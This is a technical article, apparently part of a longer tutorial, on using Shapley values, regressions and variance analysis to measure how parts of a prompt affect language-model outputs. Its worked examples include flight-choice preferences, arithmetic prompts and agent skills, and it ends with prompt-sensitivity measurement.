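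When performance is measured by accuracy, the mix of questions can change which part of the input has the higher Shapley value. For example, if part A has a value of 0.3 on mechanics questions and 0 on optics questions, while part B has 0.1 on mechanics and 0.2 on optics, then on a test with 60% mechanics and 40% optics, A's value is 0.18 and B's is 0.14. With 40% mechanics and 60% optics, A's value is 0.12 and B's is 0.16.

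A component can also be a whole prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Valuation based on Shapley Values*, used accuracy on validation questions to value entire prompts. In one of their designs, the model answers each question once under every prompt, and a vote decides the final answer. An absent prompt has no vote, so it needs no replacement. Liu and colleagues wanted to find small sets of prompts that do better than large ones, and they also suggested using the values to share profits on websites that sell prompts.

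### A model choosing between two flights

Some market researchers use language models as stand-ins for customers and treat the models' answers as preferences. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) measures how much such answers depend on the products and how much on the wording and layout of the question. The current version, from 2026, covers four models with public parameters: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Google's Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 3.8 27B.

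In the main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, Flight B costs $350 and takes two, and the model must reply with a single letter. The score is the log-odds of "A" against "B". Neither flight is the right answer, so the score measures the model's choice rather than its accuracy, and a positive Shapley value means only that a component moves the model towards Flight A. Mohammadi read the probabilities directly from the models instead of sampling answers, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences.

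Changes that no customer would notice altered the models' choice probabilities. Four zero-width spaces, invisible characters that mark where a line may break, raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. A fifth lowered it to 0.500. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Gemma 4 31B's probability never rose above 0.001 however many blank lines Mohammadi inserted, but its log-odds varied over a range of 5.19. Whether blank lines affect this model much therefore depends on whether the effect is measured in probability or log-odds.

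### Wording compared with price

Mohammadi compared the effect of wording with the effect of price, which ought to matter, using what the paper calls the edit game. The game's components are ten changes of wording or format and one change of price, which moves Flight A from $200 to $350 or back. The wording and format changes include replacing "costs" with "is priced at", "Flight" with "Option", and a comma with a semicolon. Mohammadi left out two other edits, such as replacing "do you prefer" with "would you choose", because they arguably change the meaning.

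The reference prompt is the original question. Leaving out an edit keeps the original wording, so every combination is a complete question. Eleven components have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, and Mohammadi scored them all, so the Shapley values are exact. The study repeated the calculation for sixteen versions of the question, which covered every combination of the two prices and two travel times for each flight.

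For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the absolute Shapley values of the ten edits added up to more than that of the price change on half of the sixteen versions. For the two Gemma models, the price change outweighed the ten edits combined on three quarters of the versions. Each edit alone had a much smaller value than the price change, so adding the edits together makes wording look more influential than comparing them one at a time. For Muse Glimmer, the price change had a median value of 1.51 log-odds, while the largest median for any single edit was 0.33. The sum also depends on how many edits the experimenter includes.

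Wording also changed the effect of the price. Raising Flight A's price lowered Muse Glimmer's score by 3.25 in the original question but by only 2.50 after all ten edits. Mohammadi used the scores to estimate how much the simulated customer would pay to save an hour of travel. Across the 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce, the estimate for Muse Glimmer ranged from about $47 to $86.

Mohammadi used the same wordings to test the word "only", as in "costs only $200", which is meant to make a price look small. In the original question, adding "only" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, the same change that the four invisible characters produced. But across all 1,024 wordings, adding it lowered the probability in 429, raised it in 347 and left it unchanged in 248. Muse Glimmer's scores mostly move in steps of 1/16 log-odds, so some of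 the unchanged cases may be effects too small to register. The average effect was −0.01 log-odds, and the Shapley value of "only" was 0.03.

A researcher who tested only the original wording would have reported that the phrase works, but could have reported the opposite after starting from another reasonable wording. The two Gemma models were more consistent. On this question, "only" lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings for the larger model and in 994 for the smaller one.

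### Dividing the credit among 49 pieces of text

Mohammadi's other calculation, the word game, divides a single prompt into its words. The flight question has 49 components: each price and travel time with its unit, the other words, two separate commas, two full stops and the line breaks. Mohammadi replaces an absent word with an underscore but deletes an absent line break or separate punctuation mark, so the reference prompt is mostly underscores. Since 49 components have more than 500 trillion combinations, Mohammadi estimated the values from 1,000 random orders.

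The paper summarizes the result as the attribute share, which is the sum of the absolute Shapley values for the two prices and two travel times, divided by the same sum for all 49 components. For Muse Glimmer on the main question, the share was 11.2%. The instruction to reply with one letter ends in "A or B.", and its final "B." had the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, −1.30. The median share over all sixteen versions was 8.6% for Muse Glimmer, 19.1% for Qwen, 26.3% for Gemma 4 12B and 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B.

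These percentages are low partly because only four of the 49 components are attribute values. If every component had a Shapley value of the same size, those four would receive only 8.2% of the credit. Muse Glimmer's median is close to that, so a price or travel time received about as much credit as the average component. For Gemma 4 31B, each of the four received nearly seven times as much credit as the average of the other components.

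A low share also does not mean that the models ignored the flights. In ten of the sixteen versions, one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other. In all ten, every model chose the better flight with a probability above 0.9.

Removing "$200" from the complete question changed Muse Glimmer's score by 1.88 log-odds, about ten times the price's Shapley value of 0.19. The weights in the Shapley formula explain much of this difference. With 49 components, the effect of removing the price from the complete prompt has a weight of 1/49, or about 2%. About half of the weight goes to comparisons in which at least half of the other components are missing, and a price alone among underscores gives little information about which flight to choose.

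The value of "B." may be large for a similar reason. Adding "B." alone to the reference prompt moved the score by 4.94 log-odds towards "B". The model may have repeated the only answer letter in the text, which would reveal little about how it handles a complete question.

### The choice of reference

One objection to all such values is that the reference is arbitrary. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates this objection with an invented program that recommends whether a moving company should hire an applicant. The program recommends every man and nobody else. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The task is to explain why the program recommended a man who lifts well.

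Three ways of filling in an absent fact about the applicant give different results.

| What replaces an absent fact | Value of being male | Value of lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| The fact for a random applicant | 0.10 | 0 |
| Either possibility, with equal probability | 0.50 | 0 |
| The fact for a random applicant who matches the facts present | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The average recommendation is 0.9 among these applicants, which leaves 0.1 to explain, but it would be 0.5 if men and women were equally common. The last row gives half of the credit to lifting, which the program never uses. Every applicant who lifts well is a man, so knowing that this applicant lifts well is enough to predict that the program will hire him. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) adds to this list the option of filling in the absent inputs according to a causal model of the data.

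Merrick and Taly reply that a Shapley value explains a result in contrast to a reference, so the experimenter should choose the reference to suit the question. On this view, a Shapley value has no definite meaning unless its reference is stated.

### Many Shapley values for one model

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the variety of methods makes the proof of uniqueness meaningless. The proof identifies a single way to divide a given table of scores, but it does not specify how to produce that table from a model. They tested a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. When they filled in absent inputs with values from patients who matched on the present ones, the other seven also received credit.

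Their solution, Baseline Shapley, replaces every absent input with its value in one stated reference. An input the model never uses then always gets a Shapley value of zero, and Sundararajan and Najmi give the method its own uniqueness result. Both of Mohammadi's calculations work this way. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that such methods emphasize the model's formula too much and the statistical patterns in the data too little. This objection matters less for most prompt experiments, which aim to learn how the model's answer changes when someone changes the text.

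*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) tested whether Baseline Shapley agrees with expert expectations about financial text. One of the paper's axioms requires that a word's value not be negative if replacing the reference word with the actual word never lowers the score, whatever the rest of the sentence is. Baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom because the word's value is an average of these changes in score, none of which is negative.

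In their example, FinBERT, a language model for financial text, rates the tone of a sentence about strong quarterly earnings at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. The reference is a neutral sentence about a financial statement, which scores −0.04. The word "strong" has a value of 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. The result is plausible, but the axiom restricts the values only when the model behaves as expected, and it doesn't determine which neutral sentence to use.

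Because several choices are possible, Mohammadi states the components, the reference and the scale with every result, so that readers know what the values measure. To see how much the values would change under other choices, Mohammadi repeated the word game for Qwen on the sixteen flight questions.

| Choice | Median attribute share |
|---|---|
| 49 components, underscores, log-odds | 19.1% |
| Empty text instead of underscores | 24.6% |
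| Random tokens instead of underscores (five trials) | 19.4% to 23.3% |
| Probability of "A" instead of log-odds | 16.4% |
| Logarithm of that probability | 24.2% |
| Ten phrases as components | 40.8% |
| The four attribute values, with all other text as one component | 64.7% |

The attribute values' share of the credit stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% under every alternative placeholder and scale, so the finding that they receive a minority of it does not depend on those two choices. It does depend on how the text is divided into components, because the share more than tripled when all the other text became a single component. Part of that increase comes from positive and negative Shapley values that cancel inside the merged component. The finding also depends on how an attribute is defined, since counting words such as "flights" and "costs" along with the values raised the share to 75.7%.

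The values of individual words were less stable than the share. Under the alternative placeholders, only 554 to 586 of the 784 word values kept their sign, and the median rank correlation with the original values was between 0.58 and 0.67 (1 means identical rankings). Changing the scale had less effect, with a correlation of 0.94. Some of the sign changes may be noise, because many values are close to zero and Mohammadi estimated them from random orders. Qwen's scores also varied by up to 0.31 log-odds when Mohammadi ran the same prompts in different ways. Even so, a claim that one word matters more than another needs more support than a claim about the share. All these checks used one model and one type of question.

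The edit and word games also give different results for which parts of the wording matter. Mohammadi compared the value of each edit with the total credit of the words it changes. The median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27, depending on the model. The two calculations may both be correct, since replacing "costs" with "is priced at" is a different experiment from replacing it with an underscore.

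### Prompts with gaps

A prompt with most of its words replaced by underscores is unlike the text that language models normally receive. *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) argues more generally that changing inputs freely tests a model on cases far from its training data, where its behaviour may not reflect how it handles ordinary cases. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating Shapley values, warns that filling in absent inputs independently of the others can lead to misleading conclusions when the inputs are strongly related, as the words of a sentence are.

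One remedy is to fill the gaps with text that fits the remaining words, which gives conditional Shapley values. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the probabilities this requires are usually unknown, so researchers have to approximate them. Mohammadi considers the calculation intractable for the flight question. Conditional Shapley values would also measure something different, because a word could get credit for making other words predictable. In "A or _", for example, the natural filler is "B", which would restore the component that is supposed to be absent.

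Mohammadi's robustness checks answer this objection only in part. Deleting words or replacing them with random tokens also produces unnatural text, so the similar shares do not show that natural replacements would give the same result. The edit game answers the objection better, because all of its 2,048 prompts are questions a researcher might have written. Chen and Guo's neutral sentence serves the same purpose for financial text. Both methods require someone to write suitable alternatives, and the values then measure the difference between two wordings, not the effect of including a word rather than leaving it out.

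### What an average can answer

Kumar and colleagues (2020) and Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) also objected that these averages may not answer the question someone is asking. In Mohammadi's study, Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.562 when the prompt began with "You are a consumer." Yet that sentence received only 1.0% of the credit in the word game, so anyone who relied on the credit to judge the sentence harmless would have been wrong. The sentence seems to have worked mainly by changing how the model responded to the rest of the prompt, since the attribute share rose from 21.2% to 33.5%.

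A Shapley value can even have the wrong sign for a practical decision. For Muse Glimmer, the $350 price of Flight B had a Shapley value of −0.03, slightly towards Flight B. In the complete question, however, the price moved the model towards Flight A by 1.50 log-odds, as one would expect from a high price.

Mohammadi therefore reports each component's alone and left-out effects beside its Shapley value. An experimenter deciding whether to delete a sentence from a finished prompt needs the left-out effect. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a joint change, such as the combined effect of a new price and ten edits. Neither shows whether an effect holds across wordings, which requires the individual results. For the word "only", how often it raised or lowered the probability is more informative than its average effect.

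## How can the values be computed, and how certain are they?

An exact Shapley calculation for five components and 100 questions needs 32 × 100 = 3,200 runs of the model, and ten components need 102,400. Sampling orders of the components or fitting a regression takes fewer runs but gives estimates. Even exact values are uncertain, because they depend on a limited set of questions and on a model that picks tokens partly at random.

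### Sampling random orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders, so the simplest estimate is an average over a random sample of them:

1. Shuffle the components into a random order.
2. Score the reference prompt, then add the components one at a time in that order and score the prompt after each addition.
3. Credit each component with the change in score when it entered.
4. Repeat this for *K* orders and average each component's credits.

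Evaluating one order of the *n* components takes *n* + 1 prompts and gives one measurement for each component. The credits within an order add up to the total gain if each score is used as both the end of one step and the start of the next.

The three physics hints from the previous section together raise the probability of a right answer from 0.50 to 0.98. Adding them in the order C, A, B raises it to 0.60, then 0.90, then 0.98, so the credits are 0.10 for C, 0.30 for A and 0.08 for B. Over all six orders, A's credit is 0.20 three times, 0.30 once and zero twice. The mean of these credits, 0.15, is A's Shapley value, and their standard deviation is 0.11.

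An estimate from *K* random orders has a standard error of this standard deviation divided by √*K*. For hint A that is 0.022 with 25 orders and 0.011 with 100, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Sampling is unnecessary when there are only six orders, but the formula doesn't contain the number of components, so sampling also works for long prompts. Mohammadi's 1,000 orders of 49 components required at most about 48,000 prompts.

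The standard deviation depends on how much a component's effect varies with the rest of the prompt. If the effect never varies, one sampled order is enough. Otherwise, the experimenter can estimate the standard deviation from the sampled credits and stop sampling when the error is small enough.

### Fitting an equation to the scores

The other route is regression. The experimenter writes *x*ᵢ = 1 if component *i* is present and *x*ᵢ = 0 if it is absent, and fits the equation

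score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ + error

Least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The intercept *b*₀ is the predicted score of the reference prompt, and each remaining coefficient is the predicted change in score from adding its component.

The equation has only *n* + 1 unknowns, so a small part of the score table can be enough to fit it. The choice of combinations determines which effects the experimenter can tell apart. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a plan to test five extensions of a coding agent, including a to-do list and a permission gate, with 16 of the 32 combinations. With this kind of design, an experimenter can mistake the joint effect of a pair for that of a triple. If Liu's agent experiment had used such a design, the joint effect of tool use, reasoning and reflection would have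 been indistinguishable from that of planning and memory.

### 8,192 prompts for one sum

*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* reports a regression on a complete score table. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner tested two open models, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on the question "3+2=". Before the question, each prompt had one of seven instructions or none, and any subset of ten solved examples. Five of the examples were right, such as "1+4=5", and five were wrong, such as "2+2=3". These combinations make 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts.

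The score is the probability that the model's next token is "5", divided by the same probability for the bare question, so the bare question scores exactly 1. With the bare question, the probability of "5" was 0.38 for Mistral and 0.22 for GPT-OSS.

| Component | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +0.069 | −2.929 |
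| "To do addition, add the two numbers." | +0.176 | +0.130 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | +0.134 | +0.069 |
| "To do subtraction, subtract the two numbers." | −0.037 | −0.774 |
| Right examples (range of five) | −0.033 to +0.228 | +0.127 to +0.538 |
| Wrong examples (range of five) | −0.586 to −0.093 | −0.745 to −0.085 |

All five wrong examples lowered both models' scores. The example "4+3=5" lowered them least, perhaps because it has the token "5" in the answer position. Correct examples mostly helped, though "0+1=1" slightly lowered Mistral's score.

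The instructions didn't affect the scores in the way their meaning would suggest. Telling the models to subtract when adding raised both scores a little. Asking them to pretend to be a mathematics expert barely affected Mistral, but it lowered GPT-OSS's probability of "5" from about 0.71 to about 0.04, averaged over all sets of examples. Since the score is based only on the first token, GPT-OSS may have started its answer with a word instead of a digit. We can't tell from these scores whether it did that or failed to add.

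The equation accounted for 72% of the variation in Mistral's scores and 76% in GPT-OSS's (adjusted R², which allows for the number of coefficients). But its prediction for the reference prompt, the bare question, is badly wrong. The intercepts are 1.604 for Mistral and 3.324 for GPT-OSS, where the true score is 1. For GPT-OSS, that means a predicted probability of about 0.73, when the actual probability was 0.22. The average probability over all 1,024 sets of examples without an instruction was 0.71, so examples as a group helped GPT-OSS a lot, even though its ten example coefficients add up to slightly less than zero. The equation gives each component one constant effect, so it cannot represent the first few examples mattering most.

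Lauziere and colleagues also fitted equations with joint effects of up to four examples, which have 393 coefficients. They used the lasso, which penalizes large coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero. Adjusted R² rose to 0.846 for Mistral and 0.802 for GPT-OSS. A separate procedure, which added terms one at a time, mostly selected pairs with at least one wrong example. When both examples in a pair were wrong, their joint effect was usually positive (11 of 14 pairs for Mistral, 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS), so a second wrong example did less damage than the first.

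Most of the coefficients have very small *p*-values, but these are weak evidence that the results generalize. The experiment scored every prompt and read the probabilities directly rather than sampling answers, so its results have no sampling error. But it tested only one question, so it can't show whether the same examples and instructions would have similar effects on another sum.

### Why the two routes differ

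To check the regression, Lauziere and colleagues compared its coefficients with Shapley values computed from the same scores. Because a prompt can hold only one instruction, they used their adjusted weights, which depend on how many components can appear beside the one being valued. Valuing an instruction takes 1,024 comparisons, one for each set of examples, while valuing an example takes 4,096, because the instruction and the other nine examples can vary. The correlation between coefficients and Shapley values was 0.969 for Mistral and 0.997 for GPT-OSS.

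A high correlation is what one would expect, since both numbers are averages of the same comparisons. In a full factorial experiment, every component is present in half of the prompts, and the other components are equally common in both halves. The least-squares coefficient of component *i* is then simply the mean score with *i* minus the mean score without it:

*b*ᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

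The sum includes every combination *S* that does not contain *i*. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. It gives every combination the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every size of combination the same total weight.

For tool use in Liu's table of 32 scores, the Shapley value of 0.177 is the plain average of the mean gains at the five sizes. Weighting the same gains by the number of combinations of each size gives the Banzhaf value:

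(0.237 + 4 × 0.145 + 6 × 0.151 + 4 × 0.170 + 0.183)/16 = 0.162

The gap between the two values arises mainly because the large effect on the reference prompt, 0.237, has a weight of 1/5 in the Shapley value but only 1/16 in the Banzhaf value. For reflection on the 70B model, the two values have opposite signs.

Harsanyi dividends show when the two values agree. As *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) notes for experiments on simulated climates, the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its combination. The Banzhaf value also gives each member half of a pair's dividend, but only a quarter of a triple's and an eighth of a quadruple's. The two values can therefore differ only if three or more components have a joint effect. The physics hints do:

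| Hint | Shapley value | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.115 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.265 |
| Sum | 0.48 | 0.555 |

The hints raise the probability by 0.48, but the coefficients add up to 0.075 more than that. The correlation between the columns is still exactly 1, because every coefficient exceeds the Shapley value by the same amount. The correlations of 0.969 and 0.997 likewise support using the regression to rank components, but not to divide the gain among them. The correlation for GPT-OSS also depends heavily on the two instructions with coefficients near −3, which would dominate any correlation.

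### A regression that returns Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee showed how to change the regression so that its coefficients are the Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, forces the equation to give the exact scores of the reference prompt and the complete prompt. It then gives each other combination of *s* components the weight

(*n* − 1)/[*c* × *s* × (*n* − *s*)]

where *c* is the number of combinations of that size. With five components, the weight is 0.2 for combinations of one or four and 0.067 for combinations of two or three. Prompts that are nearly empty or nearly complete thus count three times as much as those in between.

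With three components, all the weights are equal and the experimenter can easily work out the Shapley values by hand. Averaging each hint's alone and left-out effects gives 0.10 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.19 for C. These add up to 0.33, which is 0.15 short of the total gain. Splitting the shortfall equally adds 0.05 to each hint, so the Shapley values are 0.15, 0.09 and 0.24. When there are too many combinations to score, the experimenter can fit the same weighted equation to a sample of them.

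### Errors from orders, outputs and questions

Scoring every combination eliminates the error from sampling orders. The values are still uncertain because the model might have produced different outputs and the test might have contained different questions.

Randomness in the outputs affects each combination separately. Suppose each score has an independent error with standard deviation *s*. A component's Shapley value adds half of the scores and subtracts the other half, each multiplied by its weight. Independent errors combine through the squares of those weights. With five components, the 16 comparisons have weights of 1/5 (two of them), 1/20 (eight) and 1/30 (six), and each comparison involves two scores, so the standard error is

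*s* × √(2 × [2/5² + 8/20² + 6/30²]) = 0.46*s*

If each score has an error of 0.05, the Shapley value has an error of 0.023. A left-out effect, which uses only two scores, would have an error of 0.071. The Banzhaf value has a slightly smaller error than the Shapley value, 0.018, because it gives every score equal weight.

Four prompts account for three quarters of the variance in a component's Shapley value: the reference prompt, the component alone, the complete prompt, and the complete prompt without the component. Across all five components there are twelve such prompts, and an experimenter who can do extra runs should repeat those.

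Errors from the choice of questions partly cancel, because experimenters normally use the same questions for every combination. An unusually hard set lowers all the scores together, and subtracting one score from another removes this shared error. The remaining error comes from variation in how much the component helps on different questions. By additivity, a component's value on the whole test is the mean of its values on the individual questions, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of the number of questions.

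Suppose that a component corrects 20 of 100 answers and makes 10 correct ones wrong, whatever else is in the prompt. Its value is 0.10, the values for individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.54, and the standard error is 0.054. If it corrected 10 answers and made none wrong, its value would still be 0.10, but the standard error would be 0.030. Both standard errors are smaller than the 0.071 for a single comparison between two different sets of 100 questions at around 50% accuracy. They are larger than the 0.023 that would apply at that accuracy if each of the 32 prompts were tested on a different set of 100 questions, because running the same 100 questions 32 times doesn't add new questions to the sample.

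Repeating the runs reduces only the error from random outputs, while adding questions also reduces the error from the choice of questions. In Liu's experiment, the value for tool use was 9.1 times its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.019. The interval for planning implies a standard error of about 0.013. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between components in that table could therefore easily be due to chance.

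### Which properties survive random outputs

In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examined whether Shapley's conditions of efficiency, symmetry and zero value for a component with no effect still hold when the same prompt can produce different scores. They compared four ways of calculating the values.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Zero for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new run each time a score is needed | No | Yes | Yes |
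| Shapley value, stored scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Left-out effect | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails without stored scores because the calculation uses each intermediate prompt's score more than once, and the score can differ between runs. When A is added before B, the score with A alone is the end of A's step and the start of B's. If the run for A's step gives 0.80 and the run for B's gives 0.76, the credits add up to 0.04 more than the total gain. Storing and reusing each score prevents this and, for ten components, reduces the number of scores to compute from 10,240 to 1,024.

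The two properties that hold in all or nearly all cases are weaker than the table suggests, because the proofs concern observed scores. If two components have identical observed effects in every combination, they get equal values. But when outputs are random, two truly interchangeable components will rarely produce identical scores, and a component that truly has no effect will rarely get a value of exactly zero. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that they don't claim the condition of identical observed effects is likely to hold.

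They also warn that storing scores can make a model look less random than it is. Shapley values computed from the stored scores satisfy the properties exactly, even if every score came from an unrepresentative run. Averaging several runs of each prompt brings the scores closer to their true means, and storing those averages also preserves the efficiency property.

The sliding window is a cheaper approximation. It keeps most of the prompt in place, calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring components, moves along by one, and averages the results. With ten components and a window of three, it needs at most 64 prompts. Naudot and colleagues prove by counterexample that it violates efficiency and symmetry. Applied to their four-component example, the algorithm distributes 3.25 when the gain is 2, and gives 1 and 0.75 to two interchangeable components. (The paper's own figures, 1/2 and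 1/4, leave out the components outside the window, but lead to the same conclusion.)

### Cheaper ways to choose the prompts

TokenSHAP, which Horovicz and Goldshmidt published in 2024, uses random sampling to estimate Shapley values for the individual tokens of a prompt. Naudot and colleagues object that these estimates vary from one sample to the next. Later methods choose the combinations of tokens more carefully.

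*SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) estimates Shapley values for the mathematical expressions in a worked solution. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each size of combination, so the method samples up to *m* combinations for every expression and size, averages the expression's effect within each size, and then averages over sizes. For *n* expressions, this needs at most 2*mn*² scores, which grows far more slowly with *n* than the 2ⁿ needed to score every combination.

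The paper reports the error on a single worked solution with eight expressions. It was 62% with *m* = 5, 45% with 15, 12% with 25 and zero with 35. The last figure had to be zero, because no size has more than 35 combinations to sample. Even at *m* = 25, the method makes 108 of the 128 possible comparisons for each component, so a 12% error is large for such a small reduction in computation. With *m* = 25, the limit of 2*mn*² is below 2ⁿ only for prompts with 14 or more components, and the paper reports no error for prompts that long.

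*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) valued the steps of agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The method first scores the reference prompt, the complete prompt, prompts with only one step, and prompts with one step left out. It then repeatedly picks the combination of steps that adds the most useful comparisons with prompts already scored, favouring comparisons where a step's effect varies or where data are scarce. Any two scored prompts that differ by one step give a measurement of that step's effect, so one new prompt can provide several measurements. In a pilot with ten steps, 99 prompts gave 206 measurements, compared with 115 distinct ones from order sampling.

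The main test used three skills, with 9, 10 and 11 steps. The method scored at most 243, 300 and 363 combinations of steps, or 47%, 29% and 18% of the total. Liu, Zhang and colleagues plot its average error relative to the exact values, which is lower than that of order sampling and other estimators when the budget is small. They describe the estimates as biased, because the method deliberately samples some comparisons more than others, and recommend using them to rank steps rather than to measure how much each step contributes.

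The exact values in this test are rough because each combination ran on only three test cases and could score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A method can reproduce the values for those three cases perfectly and still rank the steps wrongly for other cases.

### When some orders make no sense

An agent skill may include both a script and an instruction to run it. If the instruction is present without the script, the score measures how well the agent copes with a broken document. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds parts only in orders where each part comes after the parts it needs and the parts of a section stay together.

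The result is no longer the ordinary Shapley value, and it depends on how the program draws the orders. Suppose *x* must precede *y*, while *z* can go anywhere, which leaves three valid orders. A program that picks each next part at random from those currently allowed will start with *z* half of the time, so the order *z*, *x*, *y* has probability 1/2 and the other two have probability 1/4 each. Li and colleagues accept this and treat the sampling rule as part of the value's definition.

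For a skill with 50 parts, 40 tasks, ten orders and two ways of removing a part, the full procedure would take 40,800 runs. To reduce this, they run each order on a sample of eight tasks and stop adding parts once the score is within 0.05 of the complete skill's score on those tasks. The remaining parts get zero credit for that order. By their formula, this takes about 1,900 runs, and they claim a more than tenfold reduction.

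All the prompts in an order use the same eight tasks, so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel. In the measurements with the smallest samples, this reduced the variance of a part's estimated effect to about a sixth of what it was with separately drawn tasks.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The estimated values added up to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured gain from the skill's content, while the effects of leaving parts out added up to between −10 and 4.4 times that gain. The close match between the estimated values and the gain is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the credits within each order add up to the gain on its eight tasks almost by construction, even if the method credits the wrong parts.

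Tasks not used to estimate the values provide better evidence. Deleting the lowest-valued parts first preserved performance better than choosing the deletion order by left-out effects, a language model's judgement or chance. When an editing model used the values to shorten the skills to 69% of their length on average, no benchmark showed a statistically significant change, although the interval for LiveMath, the mathematics benchmark, included a loss of 14.5 percentage points.

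The values of individual parts remain uncertain, particularly where the skill adds little. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the values of 48 parts add up to 0.052, a net gain of five successes in 96 (12 orders of eight tasks each). Li and colleagues report that the top tenth of the parts account for all of the value on this benchmark. The stopping rule may have produced some of this concentration. The agent already succeeded on 90% of the tasks without the skill's content, so on many samples of eight tasks its score would have matched the complete skill's after the first few parts, and all the later parts would have received zero.

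## How much does the score change when the same task is worded differently?

Rewording a prompt keeps all its components, so a model that responded only to meaning would score the same on every wording. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score varies across wordings with the same meaning.

### Making and checking equivalent wordings

The simplest changes affect only the layout, such as writing "ANSWER" instead of "Answer". A paraphrase changes the words or the sentence structure. Reordering moves parts of the prompt, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) also tested spelling mistakes, near-synonyms, logically equivalent instructions, and new labels for the options, such as Roman numerals instead of letters.

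A program can generate layout changes, and few people would say they alter the task. Paraphrases need checking because a slight shift in emphasis can change a question's meaning. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) made paraphrases by translating each question through a chain of languages and back into English. They then used GPT-4.1 to reject versions whose meaning had changed, and automatically selected a varied set from the rest.

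Two people compared 200 of these paraphrases with the originals. One judged that 95% kept the meaning, and the other 91%. They agreed on 89% of the pairs, but because both accepted nearly all of them, they would have agreed on about 87% by chance. Of the 25 pairs that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only three. Most of the paraphrases therefore probably keep the meaning, but this check can't reliably identify the ones that don't.

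Any remaining paraphrases that change the task's meaning make wording look more important than it is. Kunievsky and Evans argue that these paraphrases are unlikely to explain differences between models, since every model received the same prompts. That is plausible, but a model that detects changes in meaning more reliably would respond to them more, and would then look more sensitive to wording.

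### Mean, spread or worst case

Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied the punctuation, spacing and capitalization of prompts and reported the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. According to Kunievsky and Evans's summary, the largest spread was 76 percentage points, and neither larger models nor solved examples in the prompt eliminated the sensitivity to format. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. The paraphrases changed the models' scores and their ranking.

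The best way to summarize scores across wordings depends on what the summary is for. Suppose model A scores 0.70 under each of ten wordings, while model B scores 0.80 under eight and 0.40 under two. B has the higher mean, 0.72, but A has the higher worst score. The mean suits a service whose users phrase their requests in many ways, but if a single bad wording could do serious harm, the worst score is the better summary. The best score matters when searching for a good prompt, which is a different problem from measuring sensitivity to wording.

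The spread and the worst case also depend on chance and on how many wordings the experimenter tries. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording, its accuracy will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. Over ten runs, the best and worst scores will differ by about 15 points on average. An experimenter who used a new wording for each run could mistake that gap for prompt sensitivity.

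Reporting the whole distribution of scores avoids choosing one summary, but running every question under every wording takes a lot of compute. PromptEval (Maia Polo et al., 2024) runs only some of the question-wording pairs. It estimates how hard each question is and how well each wording works, then uses these estimates to predict the missing results. With 100 prompt templates for MMLU, it could estimate the distribution using only as much compute as running the benchmark twice.

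### Task, wording and repeated runs

A model's answers vary because the tasks differ, the wordings differ, and the model picks tokens partly at random. An analysis of variance separates these three sources. In the invented example below, a model estimates how many minutes each of two bicycle trips takes. The experimenter words each question in two ways, and the model responds to each wording with one of two equally likely answers.

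| Trip | Wording | Possible answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | First | 13 or 21 | 17 |
| Short | Second | 19 or 27 | 23 |
| Long | First | 23 or 31 | 27 |
| Long | Second | 29 or 37 | 33 |

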